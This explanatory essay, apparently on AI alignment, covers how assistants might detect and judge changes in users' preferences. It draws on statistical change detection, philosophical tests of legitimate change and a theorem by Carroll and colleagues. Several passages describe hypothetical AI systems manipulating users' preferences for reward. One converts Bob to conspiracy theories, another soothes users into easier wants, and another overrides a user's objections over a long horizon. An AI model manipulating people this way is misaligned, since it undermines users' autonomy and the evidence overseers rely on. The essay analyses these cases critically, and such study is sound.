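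Suppose Alice gives enjoying burgers a weight of 0.4 and health a weight of 0.7, and her satisfaction from each grows with the square root of the share of dinners devoted to it. The weighted total is highest when $0.4^2/(0.4^2+0.7^2)$ of her dinners are burgers, or about one in four. An assistant that understood this would expect her to have a burger on some nights and not on others, whereas the contradiction rule would count every switch as a change in her preferences.

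Underdefined values are harder to handle. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a person who has never thought about liposuction. He will oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by" and favour it if it begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong would have the AI estimate the weight the person would give the matter in futures where he thinks about it without the AI unduly influencing him, and then average over those futures. Armstrong says defining these futures is vitally important and that he hasn't yet done it. The average can also fail to match any of the futures. If the person is equally likely to end up caring fully or not at all, the AI will act as though he half cares.

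A person also doesn't have to resolve every conflict by argument. *Toy model #6*, from the same line of Armstrong's work, treats rationality as only one way of settling contradictory preferences. People often keep a view even though they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, which can be sensible if they reason badly. An assistant shouldn't assume that Alice must give up one of two conflicting preferences just because someone has pointed out the conflict.

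### Counting only broken meta-preferences

A more careful rule would flag a contradiction only when a person goes against a strongly held meta-preference. A request for a burger would count only if she had told her assistant to refuse exactly that request. This rule would greatly reduce false alarms. It would also flag Bob's conversion, which the original Bob had ruled out in advance.

But the rule also fires when Derek gives up his ambition to be a poet, and whenever Diana is too tired to want the nudges she asked for. So it doesn't distinguish between three people whom a designer might well want to treat differently.

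Meta-preferences also conflict with each other. In a discussion of *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong remarked that human values are contradictory, "meta-values especially so". A person may want to be both more spontaneous and more reliable. If a friend calls on Saturday with a better idea than what she had already planned, she will go against one of these wishes whatever she does. Armstrong combines meta-values by putting them in an order, letting each one raise or lower the weights of those after it, and averaging the results over every possible order (more than three and a half million for ten values), so that no value gains an advantage by going first. This method gives the AI a definite set of weights, but the person still has to act against one of her wishes.

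Some people also have a meta-preference against being told what they want. If the AI tells them its estimate of their values, they will, on principle, say their values are something else. The AI would then have caused the contradiction that triggers its rule. Armstrong wasn't sure how to resolve this or how much of a problem it was.

Strong meta-preferences are also limited as evidence because they seldom come up. Someone may face a real test of her loyalty or courage only twice in ten years. If she acts against one of these preferences, the assistant has good reason to ask her about it and to watch related choices more closely. But to find out whether the change will last, the assistant needs something it can observe often.

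### How much adults' values change

Before choosing a test, a designer needs some idea of how much change is normal, but the evidence is limited. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) points out that most studies compare people of different ages at one time, and only a handful follow the same adults over time. Most of those lasted between three months and three years, often with samples that don't represent the population.

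Older people tend to put more weight on tradition and security than younger people do, and less on novelty and personal success. But, as *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022) explains, comparing age groups at a single point in time can't show whether older people changed as they aged or have held these values since growing up in a different period. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure the same people's values more than once.

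*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two long German panels, one of highly educated peace activists and the other representative of the population. Contrary to the consensus in the field, it found that people's values kept developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in listing three likely sources of such change: events that affect a whole society, such as war or economic crisis; the physical decline that comes with age; and personal events such as marriage or retirement. These studies mainly describe averages, and an average can stay flat while individuals move in opposite directions. A designer can learn from them that some movement over decades is ordinary, but not how much would be strange for Alice.

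Asking her to predict it may not help. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published surveys of more than 19,000 adults. Some people reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had just become who they would always be.

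Later work has made the finding look less general. The surveys compared predictions with memories, so part of the gap could come from exaggerated memories of past change. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (2020) warns that the changes people perceive in themselves can differ substantially from the real ones. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019) found that the size of the gap varies between cultures. One explanation it tested is that British participants like to think they have improved greatly and have little left to improve.

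Some predictions of no change may also be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open over the past ten years and expected to stay about as open over the next ten. Openness follows a similar course on average, rising until adolescence and then staying about level until old age.

People also don't underestimate every kind of change equally. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) compared laypeople's beliefs about change with the results of long-term studies. The median rate at which laypeople underestimated net change was 90% for the main personality traits, but only 14% for variables related to self and identity. The comparison concerned people in general, so it doesn't test whether Alice can predict her own values, but it weakens the assumption that people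 always expect too little change. If Alice says she will never want fast food again, her assistant should take this as a statement of what she wants now, and estimate the chance that it will last from how people's preferences develop.

### Adding up small departures

Factories have long had a similar problem. A machine that fills bottles puts slightly different amounts in each one, and its operators need to know when the average has moved. If they check each bottle separately, they will catch a large fault but may miss a small, lasting one for a long time. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the expected amount until there is strong evidence that the average has moved.

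To use it on a person, an assistant needs some score it can measure repeatedly, and the score's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (its typical spread) from a period when she was stable. It converts each new score $x_i$ into $y_i = (x_i - \mu)/\sigma$, which says how many standard deviations the score lies above the old mean. It then keeps two totals, one for upward and one for downward changes, which both start at zero:

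$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k)$$

$$C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - k)$$

The alarm goes off when either total passes a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is subtracted at every step to keep ordinary variation from building up. The totals can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period could push them so low that a real change would take longer to detect. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting $k$ to half the size of the shift to be detected. No other test with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of exactly that size faster on average. A common setting is $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, which is meant to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

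The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a run of simulated numbers. They could be weekly scores out of 100 for how far Alice puts convenience before health. Her old mean is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. From week 8, her true mean is about 6.5 points higher.

| Week | Score | $y_i$ | Upward total $C_i^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
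| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The highest score comes in week 4, before anything has changed. An assistant that reacted to single surprising scores would have reacted then. The CUSUM total rises to 2.13 that week and falls almost to zero by week 7. After the real change, it rises every week and passes 5 in week 12, the fifth week of the new pattern. It does so even though none of the later scores is as high as the one in week 4.

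The total is less accurate for dating the change. It was last zero in week 1, so an assistant that took that week as the start of the change would look for causes starting about six weeks too early.

The chapter also compares CUSUM with a test that raises an alarm only when a single score lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. The table gives the average number of scores before each test raises an alarm.

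| True shift, in standard deviations | Single-score test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for very large ones, so factories often run both tests. A designer can get faster warnings by lowering $h$, but false alarms become more frequent. With $h = 4$, CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 8 scores instead of 10, and false alarms come about every 168 scores instead of every 465.

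When an assistant already has a reason to suspect a change, it can detect the change faster by starting both totals at $h/2$ instead of zero. Engineers sometimes do this after repairing a machine, in case the repair didn't work. It cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 scores to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. An assistant could do this after Alice changes jobs or breaks a strong meta-preference, but doing it every week would make false alarms much more common.

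The same idea works for yes-or-no choices such as dinners. Each choice adds to the total the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the new pattern than under the old one. Suppose the assistant is checking whether Alice has gone from a burger every fourth night to one every second night. A burger then adds $\ln(0.5/0.25)$, or 0.69, and any other dinner subtracts 0.41. With the limit at 4, one burger is far from enough to set off the alarm, but six in a row starting from zero will do it. If she does move to every second night, the alarm will take about four weeks.

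### Where people differ from machines

For a single preference scored weekly, 465 observations take about nine years, so one false alarm in that time seems tolerable. But an assistant would probably watch many preferences at once. If it ran the test on 50 unrelated scores, it would get a false alarm about every nine weeks. It would have to watch fewer preferences, raise the limit, or accept that most of its alarms should lead to nothing more drastic than asking the person a question.

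The figure of 465 also holds only if each score is independent of the last. Moods and circumstances carry over from week to week, so a bad month at work can push four weekly scores in the same direction. False alarms will then be more frequent than the table shows. The assistant can reduce them by spacing out its observations or by modelling the carry-over, but both make it slower to notice a real change.

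A lasting change takes longer to detect in people whose answers are unsteady. The 153 participants whose answers and models both shifted would have a large $\sigma$, so the same movement in their values would amount to fewer standard deviations. Even a very slow slide will eventually set off the alarm if the assistant keeps the original mean as its baseline, but it may never do so if the assistant keeps updating the mean to match recent scores.

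### An alarm says nothing about better or worse

In automated factories, a CUSUM alarm often triggers a correction directly. In the worked run, the textbook's formula estimates the new mean at 55.19, so the machine would lower the process by 5.19 to return it to 50. An assistant that did this to Alice would steer her back to last year's tastes whenever she outgrew them, which is a form of lock-in. The factory can correct automatically because its engineers have decided that 50 is the right value, but nobody has decided that last year's tastes are the right ones for Alice.

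The test would also treat very different changes alike. Suppose one woman starts going out three evenings a week after recovering from depression, and another does so because she has met people who gamble. If the assistant counts evenings out, the two can produce the same totals and set off the alarm in the same week. The alarm only gives the assistant a rough period in which to look for a cause.

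## How the change came about

To judge whether the change is an improvement, the assistant needs a standard, but the person's standards are what changed. The original Bob thinks his conversion is a disaster, while the converted Bob thinks it opened his eyes, so an assistant that sides with either has already chosen whose values count.

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann proposes that a change in a person's preferences is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new preferences are. Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy. A voter can think a new government is dreadful and still accept it as legitimate because it won a fair election.

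One critic replied that people's deepest values never change, only their views about how to serve them. If so, an assistant could judge any change by those values. But the critic conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have such fixed values and often can't tell which of their values are the deep ones. So an assistant can't count on finding fixed values in Alice.

### Three people who come to love jazz

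On Ammann's account, a change is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can slow, halt or redirect it while it is happening.

Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend and falls asleep. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention, but eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does. He could have given up at any point.

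Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. She may have chosen to go to the first meetings, but the cult's methods then took away most of her control. She and Daniel end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste itself can't be what is wrong in her case.

Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. Within weeks they are obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it. Finley didn't set out to like jazz. The company designed its system largely to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody drugged Finley, and they could have closed the app. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

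Most of the changes an assistant sees will probably be more like Finley's than Elsa's. The assistant could check whether Finley ever tried and failed to cut down, and whether the interest lasts when the feed is off. The concerts and books suggest that it does.

This account can also distinguish Bob from Diana, whose scores were identical. If Diana hired the trainer and can switch it off, she is directing the change. The original Bob wanted never to see conspiracy theories, but the AI showed them to him anyway.

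But people can't stop some worthwhile changes halfway, such as having a child. Another critic compared these changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. A person can still direct such a change when she enters it, so what she knew at that point matters more.

### Five ways preferences change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list five ways in which preferences change:

- **Learning.** Alice finds out that her usual salad dressing is mostly sugar and stops ordering it.
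- **Reflection.** A father who works weekends to support his family realises that he never sees them, and cuts his hours.
- **Adaptation.** A boy in a village without a secondary school stops wanting to go to one.
- **Drift.** The tenants' lawyer gradually comes to side with landlords.
- **Volition.** Daniel sets out to love jazz.

When Alice's preferences change through learning or reflection, an assistant can usually treat the change as better information about the same values, so her extrapolated values can guide it. Extrapolation doesn't give it that guidance when the change comes from adaptation, drift or volition.

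The boundary between learning and a change in values isn't sharp. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people learn what they find pleasant, and that this can change what they value for its own sake. Derek, who became a poet and hated it, may have changed his values, or he may have learned what a poet's life is like. If he learned this, his assistant has a good reason to let him quit. Bob would also say he had learned something, but what he came to believe is false. So a designer who wants an assistant to follow preference changes that come from learning has to check whether the new beliefs are true.

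Drift isn't always a reason to stop following someone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant lets a person's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, volition and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. A designer then needs a further test for which kinds are acceptable, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Frankfurt: wanting the desire

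In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person has free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. This test works well for an addict who hates his craving. According to teaching material from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks this addict's will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants. An assistant using the test would side with his wish to quit.

Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who wants to have his craving and would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it (*Frankfurt's Theory*, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi). He passes the test, and some people may accept that result. The test's result is harder to accept in a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which Colburn (2011) discusses in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. A woman who grew up believing that she must obey her husband doesn't want to wash the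 dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. A test that always favours the higher-order desire would support her wish to obey, although that wish may only be the product of her upbringing. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she left the dishes and tried to change the wish to obey.

Alice's instruction to refuse her fast food also expresses a higher-order desire. The instruction would carry less weight if she had given it after a month of advertising from a diet company, so an assistant has to look at where higher-order desires come from too.

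### Christman: accepting how the desire developed

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of a desire's history in 1991, and Mele (1993) quotes its three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person didn't resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have if she had. Second, her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Elsa probably fails the test, because without the drugs and the pressure she would have resisted what the cult was doing to her.

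People can value the result of a process they disliked. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) gives the example of someone who loves playing the piano but hated their teacher's methods. A pupil who would have resisted those lessons fails the 1991 test, even though her love of the piano seems to be her own.

The philosophers Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman built a later version of the test from parts of Christman's work. The person imagines reflecting at length, in a variety of conditions, on how she came to have a trait. She fails if she would then feel that the trait has no place in a life story she could accept. The pianist passes. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, applies this version to Jane, who has devoted her life to relieving poverty. During an operation, a surgeon secretly gives her miserly desires and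 the conviction that she should have them, and she wakes up as a contented miser. If she would disown her miserliness on learning what the surgeon did, she fails the test, which seems right.

But the surgeon could also have weakened his patient's dislike of having desires implanted. De Marco calls this patient Sadie. She might resent the operation and still not feel alienated from her miserliness, so she passes the test, even though the surgeon made her a miser in the same way he made Jane one.

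### Mele: bypassing a person's judgement

The philosopher Alfred Mele looks at whether a change bypassed the person's capacity to assess and revise her own values. De Marco (2021) discusses Mele's example of Paul, a selfish father, in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*. While Paul sleeps, scientists erase his selfish values and implant those of a devoted father. He wakes up wanting to take out a loan for his daughter's college fees. He supposes he has grown tired of being selfish, and on reflection he embraces his new values wholeheartedly.

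Mele holds that a person isn't directly responsible for an action if four things are all true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do this kind of thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, which he didn't consent to or bring about, suddenly and radically changed his values and made the action attractive.
4. Either he can't do otherwise because his new values make the choice seem so clear, or any ability to do otherwise comes only from values that the manipulators gave him.

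Paul meets all four, so he deserves no credit for the loan. De Marco's counterexample is Matt, who spent years overcoming his selfishness to become a good father. The scientists erase his parental values and add nothing. He wakes up and borrows money for a car instead of for his daughter's education. His desire for a car is old, so Mele's conditions don't cover him. De Marco would therefore extend them to cases where the manipulators made a desire stronger only by removing the values that competed with it. A recommender system might do something similar to Alice by never showing her anything about health.

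Mele meant these conditions to cover only clear cases. If a feed took two years to convert Bob, the change wouldn't be sudden enough to count. The underlying idea applies more widely. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that a change can bypass someone's judgement without any manipulator. De Marco's examples include a brain tumour that changes a person's desires. An assistant that looked only for manipulators would miss changes like this.

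Sharp and Wasserman also suggest that a person is less likely to accept a change on reflection if it was abrupt or she didn't consent to it. An assistant could observe both kinds of evidence. De Marco adds that when a change bypasses someone's judgement, the lack of consent is part of what is wrong with it.

People can also make an implanted value their own. De Marco suggests that Sadie could become as responsible as any other miser if she examined her miserliness properly, drawing on attitudes she held before the operation, and accepted it. So her assistant doesn't have to hold her to her old generosity for life. It could show her what she used to care about, give her time and then ask again what she wants.

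### Elster: preferences shrunk to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference and contrasts it with character planning, in which a person knowingly adjusts her aims to her limits. A footballer who takes up coaching after an injury might be an example of character planning. Elster says one difference is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while people plan their character according to meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer.

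This settles the fox's case. But Colburn imagines someone who is always very hungry and deliberately learns to like cheap food so that she can afford enough of it. She changes because she is hungry, yet she seems to be planning sensibly. The fox's change was unconscious, but that alone doesn't make it a problem, since hardly anyone consciously cultivates the desire to sleep either.

Colburn considers an influence covert if it explains a preference only as long as it stays hidden. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. A customer who finds out will either think of another reason to want ice cream or start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knows he believes it only because he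 can't reach them.

An assistant could test this by telling a person what it suspects caused her new preference and seeing whether she keeps it. If she drops it, that is strong evidence that the preference depended on her not knowing the cause. Keeping it is weaker evidence that the preference is her own, because people easily make up reasons, as the choice blindness experiment showed.

Elster also observes that adaptive preferences usually involve thinking less of options that are out of reach, while character planning usually involves thinking more of options that are within reach. Someone who missed a promotion might show the first pattern by saying "only idiots go into management", or the second by saying "I like having my evenings free". Neither remark proves how the person's preferences changed, but the first gives an assistant more reason to ask.

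### Callard: working towards a value

In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard starts with a puzzle about how people can give themselves new values. The new values must be either continuous with the old ones or not. If they are continuous, it isn't clear that the person has really changed, and if they aren't, it isn't clear how the person brought the change about.

Callard's answer is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) uses the example of learning to appreciate classical music. The learner knows that her appreciation is defective and feels that she needs to improve it. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* treats a liberal arts education as a model case.

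Daniel is clearly an aspirant, but a classmate who takes the music course only for the credits is not. Both might accept a reward for attending concerts, but Daniel would turn it down if it stopped helping him love the music.

Aspiration excludes too much to serve as a general test. If a friend drags you to choir practice and you end up loving it, you weren't aspiring to anything. The test may also include too much. A recruit to a racist group might sense that the older members see something he doesn't, and work hard to see it too. A defender of the test could say that the recruit isn't approaching a real value, but that would be judging the content of the change again.

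### Four hard cases

To compare the tests, consider four people:

- A depressed woman takes antidepressants, knowing what they are for, and two months later she wants company again.
- A bereaved man goes to church with a colleague for the company, and one evening he finds that he believes.
- A woman whose family kept her out of school now says that she never wanted an education.
- A man who knows that nicotine is addictive starts smoking because he wants to be a smoker. Three years later he is content with a pack a day.

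The philosophers didn't judge these exact people, so the entries in the table are inferences from their tests.

| Test | Antidepressants | Religious conversion | Resignation | Addictive habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammann: can the person steer the change? | Mostly passes: she chose the drug and can stop | Mostly passes: he can leave, though he didn't direct the moment of belief | Fails: she had no way to change course | Passes at first, less so as quitting gets harder |
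| Frankfurt: does the person want the desire? | Passes | Passes | Passes if she is glad not to want schooling | Passes: he is a willing addict |
| Christman, later version: would the person accept it, knowing its history? | Probably passes | Passes unless he would put it down to grief | Unclear: she might disown it or shrug | Passes unless craving distorts his reflection |
| Mele: did it suddenly bypass the person's judgement? | Passes: she consented | Probably passes | Not covered: the change was slow | Passes: he chose to start |
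| Elster and Colburn: must the cause stay hidden? | Passes | Unclear | Fails | Passes: he knows the cause |
| Callard: was the person working towards a new value? | Doesn't fit: she wanted her old values back | Fails: he went for the company | Fails | Passes if he was learning to appreciate smoking |

The smoker passes nearly every test because most of them are about whether a desire is a person's own, and his desire to smoke is his own. The tests don't settle whether his assistant should reorder the cigarettes. Only the result under Ammann's account changes much over time, so an assistant using that account would watch for failed attempts to quit.

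The antidepressants work on the brain without persuading the woman of anything, so a rule against every change that bypasses reasoning would exclude them. They are acceptable because she consented to them. If her husband had hidden the same drug in her tea, she would have had no chance to judge it. But her consent covers only what she understood. If the drug had a rare effect on her personality that nobody warned her about, her agreement to take it would give the AI little reason to follow that change.

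A designer's choice between Frankfurt's test and Elster's matters most for the woman who missed school. If she is content, she passes Frankfurt's test, but she fails Elster's because of how she became content. Elster's answer seems better here. Her assistant could mention that evening classes exist, since the lack of any option may have produced her preference, but Elster's answer doesn't mean it should nag her about them.

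### When the person approves, and when the result is good or terrible

A brainwashed person usually endorses the result. Elsa might well recommend the cult to her assistant. So an assistant can learn little from a person's approval after the change if the same process could have produced that approval. De Marco instead considers the values a person had just before the change, and whether she could use them to assess it. To do the same, an assistant would need a record from that time.

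Sharp and Wasserman add that a person has lost the ability to reflect competently on a trait if nothing she could learn about her past would make her reject it. An assistant could therefore ask Elsa what would change her mind about the cult. It would be a bad sign if she said "nothing", but a more careful manipulator could leave her able to give a better answer, as Sadie's manipulator did.

Another objection is that some unchosen changes are good. Paul's daughter gets to go to college, and people who move to a new town often pick up their neighbours' values without deciding to. *Autonomy and History* argues that both tests of a desire's origins and tests that require a deliberate decision to keep it are too strict, because many desires that are a person's own would fail them. Mele also denies that bypassing someone's judgement always removes their responsibility.

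Ammann accepts that requiring legitimacy means missing some good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. But Ammann thinks giving up legitimacy would risk something much worse.

An assistant doesn't always face that trade-off, because it can still help someone whose preferences changed illegitimately. It could help Paul apply for the loan and also tell him that his priorities changed overnight and that he should find out why. So an illegitimate change isn't always harmful drift.

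The opposite problem is that a well-run process can produce terrible values. Imagine a man who reads widely, argues with friends who disagree, takes a few months to think, and concludes that he should drive his neighbours out because of their religion. He directed the change throughout and could have stopped, so it is legitimate on Ammann's account. One reply is that nobody has to help a person act on a value just because it is legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might refuse to harm other people directly, however the request arose. That refusal wouldn't cover a case where the man's reasoning leads him to starve himself.

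Another proposal is to tolerate a wide range of values but nothing outside it. But the limits are hard to define exactly, and common sense about them has changed dramatically over the centuries. Testing each change separately also can't rule out a series of legitimate changes that ends in values the person would never have agreed to.

### The five conditions of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to turn several of these ideas into limits an engineer could write down. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate. It may use only policies that meet five conditions: inner coherence, reflective endorsement, bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment under uncertainty.

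Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values. If $D_t$ is the disagreement between layers at time $t$, the condition is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the conflict the designer will tolerate and $\gamma$, at most 1, can give later conflict less weight. One way to measure $D_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in bits runs from 0, when two layers recommend the same choices, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Suppose Alice's cravings would have her choose a burger 90% of the time and her values 20% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.40. If the assistant persuades her to stop caring about her health, so that both layers say 90%, it falls to 0. So an AI can meet this condition by weakening her values. It would also have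 to infer the layers in the first place, because it sees only what she says and does.

Reflective endorsement requires that the person's regret about what happened not exceed a set amount at the end of some period. It's easy to measure this roughly by asking the person. But it has the same weakness as the final reward objective, because Bob has no regrets once he is a believer.

Bounded influence limits how far, and how fast, the AI moves a person from where she would otherwise have been. Let $\bar\theta_t^{\pi}$ be her expected preferences at time $t$ under the AI's policy and $\bar\theta_t^{0}$ her expected preferences under a baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. With $d$ as a measure of distance, the condition is

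$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(\bar\theta_t^{\pi}, \bar\theta_t^{0}) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad d(\bar\theta_t^{\pi}, \bar\theta_t^{0}) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step.}$$

Nobody can observe how Alice would have developed without her assistant. Researchers can estimate an average effect with a randomised experiment. In one, some Facebook users were assigned to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 US election, and political polarisation fell. But an average doesn't show the effect on Alice herself. Comparing expected preferences can also hide large changes. If an AI is equally likely to make her a zealot for a cause or against it, her expected position may not change.

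Epistemic integrity requires that the AI doesn't, on average, increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. It doesn't cover moral disagreements. For predictions, the error can be measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose Alice gives a 20% chance that her cholesterol will rise this year, and it does. Her score is $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$. If conversations with the assistant had first lowered her estimate to 10%, her score would have been 0.81. Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest condition to test where good evidence exists. The AI that fed Bob conspiracy theories would also fail it, and showing this wouldn't require judging his values.

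Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the AI is of what a person wants, the more it should keep her options open. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. Kanwal and Tran argue that empowerment should also cover how free she remains to change her beliefs and preferences, but they give no formula for that.

They also leave the distance measures, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They acknowledge that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when the person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. In the smoker's case, an assistant that did nothing would fully satisfy bounded influence.

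### What evaluators can already score

Evaluators have begun to score some of this from conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, includes a rubric for deciding whether the AI distorted a user's values. A user who thinks the AI's view over, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values counts as having learned, even if her position changed. The rubric also excludes doubts that came from therapy, religion or other people. But Elsa might also feel that her new values are authentic. And because the rubric covers only influence within a single conversation, it could miss a change spread over hundreds.

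*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores the AI's conduct instead, so evaluators don't have to guess what happened in the user's mind. A reply loses five points for directly pressuring a user to abandon a stated value, four for telling her to act directly against it, and three for subtler steering, such as bringing up counterarguments she didn't ask for. This scoring would penalise some manipulation, but also an assistant that gave the man who wants to drive out his neighbours a good argument against doing so.

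## When the AI itself causes the change

An assistant that applies a stopping rule to Alice gets most of its evidence from her. It watches her choices for a lasting change, asks her how the change happened, and may check whether she approves of it. If she has talked to the assistant every day for two years, it may have affected all of this evidence. It may have picked the restaurants she now chooses between and suggested the reasons she now gives.

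The assistant's influence on Alice would matter less if it were small and random. But developers train assistants partly on how satisfied users are, and one way to satisfy Alice is to soothe her worries until she wants something easier to provide. The assistant can do this without planning to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises satisfaction.

### What counts as influence

To say that an AI changed someone, a researcher has to say how that person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the AI with an inaction baseline, an AI that does nothing. They assume that some action amounts to doing nothing, and write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of always taking it.

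A person's natural reward evolution is the way her cognitive state would develop under that policy. Chance plays a part in anyone's life, so it is a probability distribution over possible paths $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. A policy $\pi$ influences her if it changes that distribution:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

By this definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence a person exactly when every policy that is optimal under it changes the distribution of her preferences.

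"Natural" and "influence" are neutral terms here. Alice's natural evolution might include depression, a bad marriage and exposure to advertising, while a good piano teacher influences her pupils. The definition of an incentive also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that is rewarded only for acting at random. It gains nothing by changing anyone, but if random actions happen to change people, its objective still creates an incentive to influence by this definition. Some other researchers count only cases where the AI's reward depends on the change, because they assume accidental effects are usually more innocent. The broader definition seems safer for a stopping rule, because an accidental change can distort the evidence just as much.

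### Why a long horizon favours changing the person

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories produced a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 1) for the real-time objective, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment.

The theorem covers a simple kind of world. The person has two possible cognitive states, old and new, and starts in the old one. Nothing happens by chance, the number of situations is finite, only one particular action by the AI can change her, and she can't change back. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average score per step over an endless run that starts with the world in state $s$ and the person in state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the world at the start, $s'$ the world just after the change, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change her. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive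 number $\epsilon$,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon.$$

If the AI can satisfy the changed person better on average than it could ever satisfy the original one, real-time reward gives it an incentive to influence her whenever the planning horizon $H$ is long enough, because changing her is then optimal.

In the proof, as in Bob's scores, the AI takes a single loss and then makes a gain that keeps growing. After the change, it gains on average more than $\epsilon$ points per step over any policy that leaves her alone. There are only finitely many such policies, so some horizon is long enough for the AI to outscore them all.

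Suppose that changing Alice loses 1,000 points because she hates the process, and that the new Alice gives one extra point a day. The extra points make up for the loss in under three years. If she hated the process five times as much, they would take just under fourteen years. So however strongly she objects, the AI will override her if it counts points over a long enough period.

The theorem doesn't show that the change is bad for her. Someone who learns to love difficult novels might also enjoy her evenings more for the rest of her life. The theorem's assumptions are also strict, and Bob's case doesn't meet them because he recovers whenever the AI stops. But the result in his case was the same, since the AI could keep going.

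### Why a short horizon doesn't solve the problem

If long planning creates the incentive, a designer might limit how far ahead the AI plans. This removes some kinds of influence. An AI trained to plan ten steps ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes fifty steps to carry out, and its training doesn't reward a manipulation whose benefits appear only after fifty steps.

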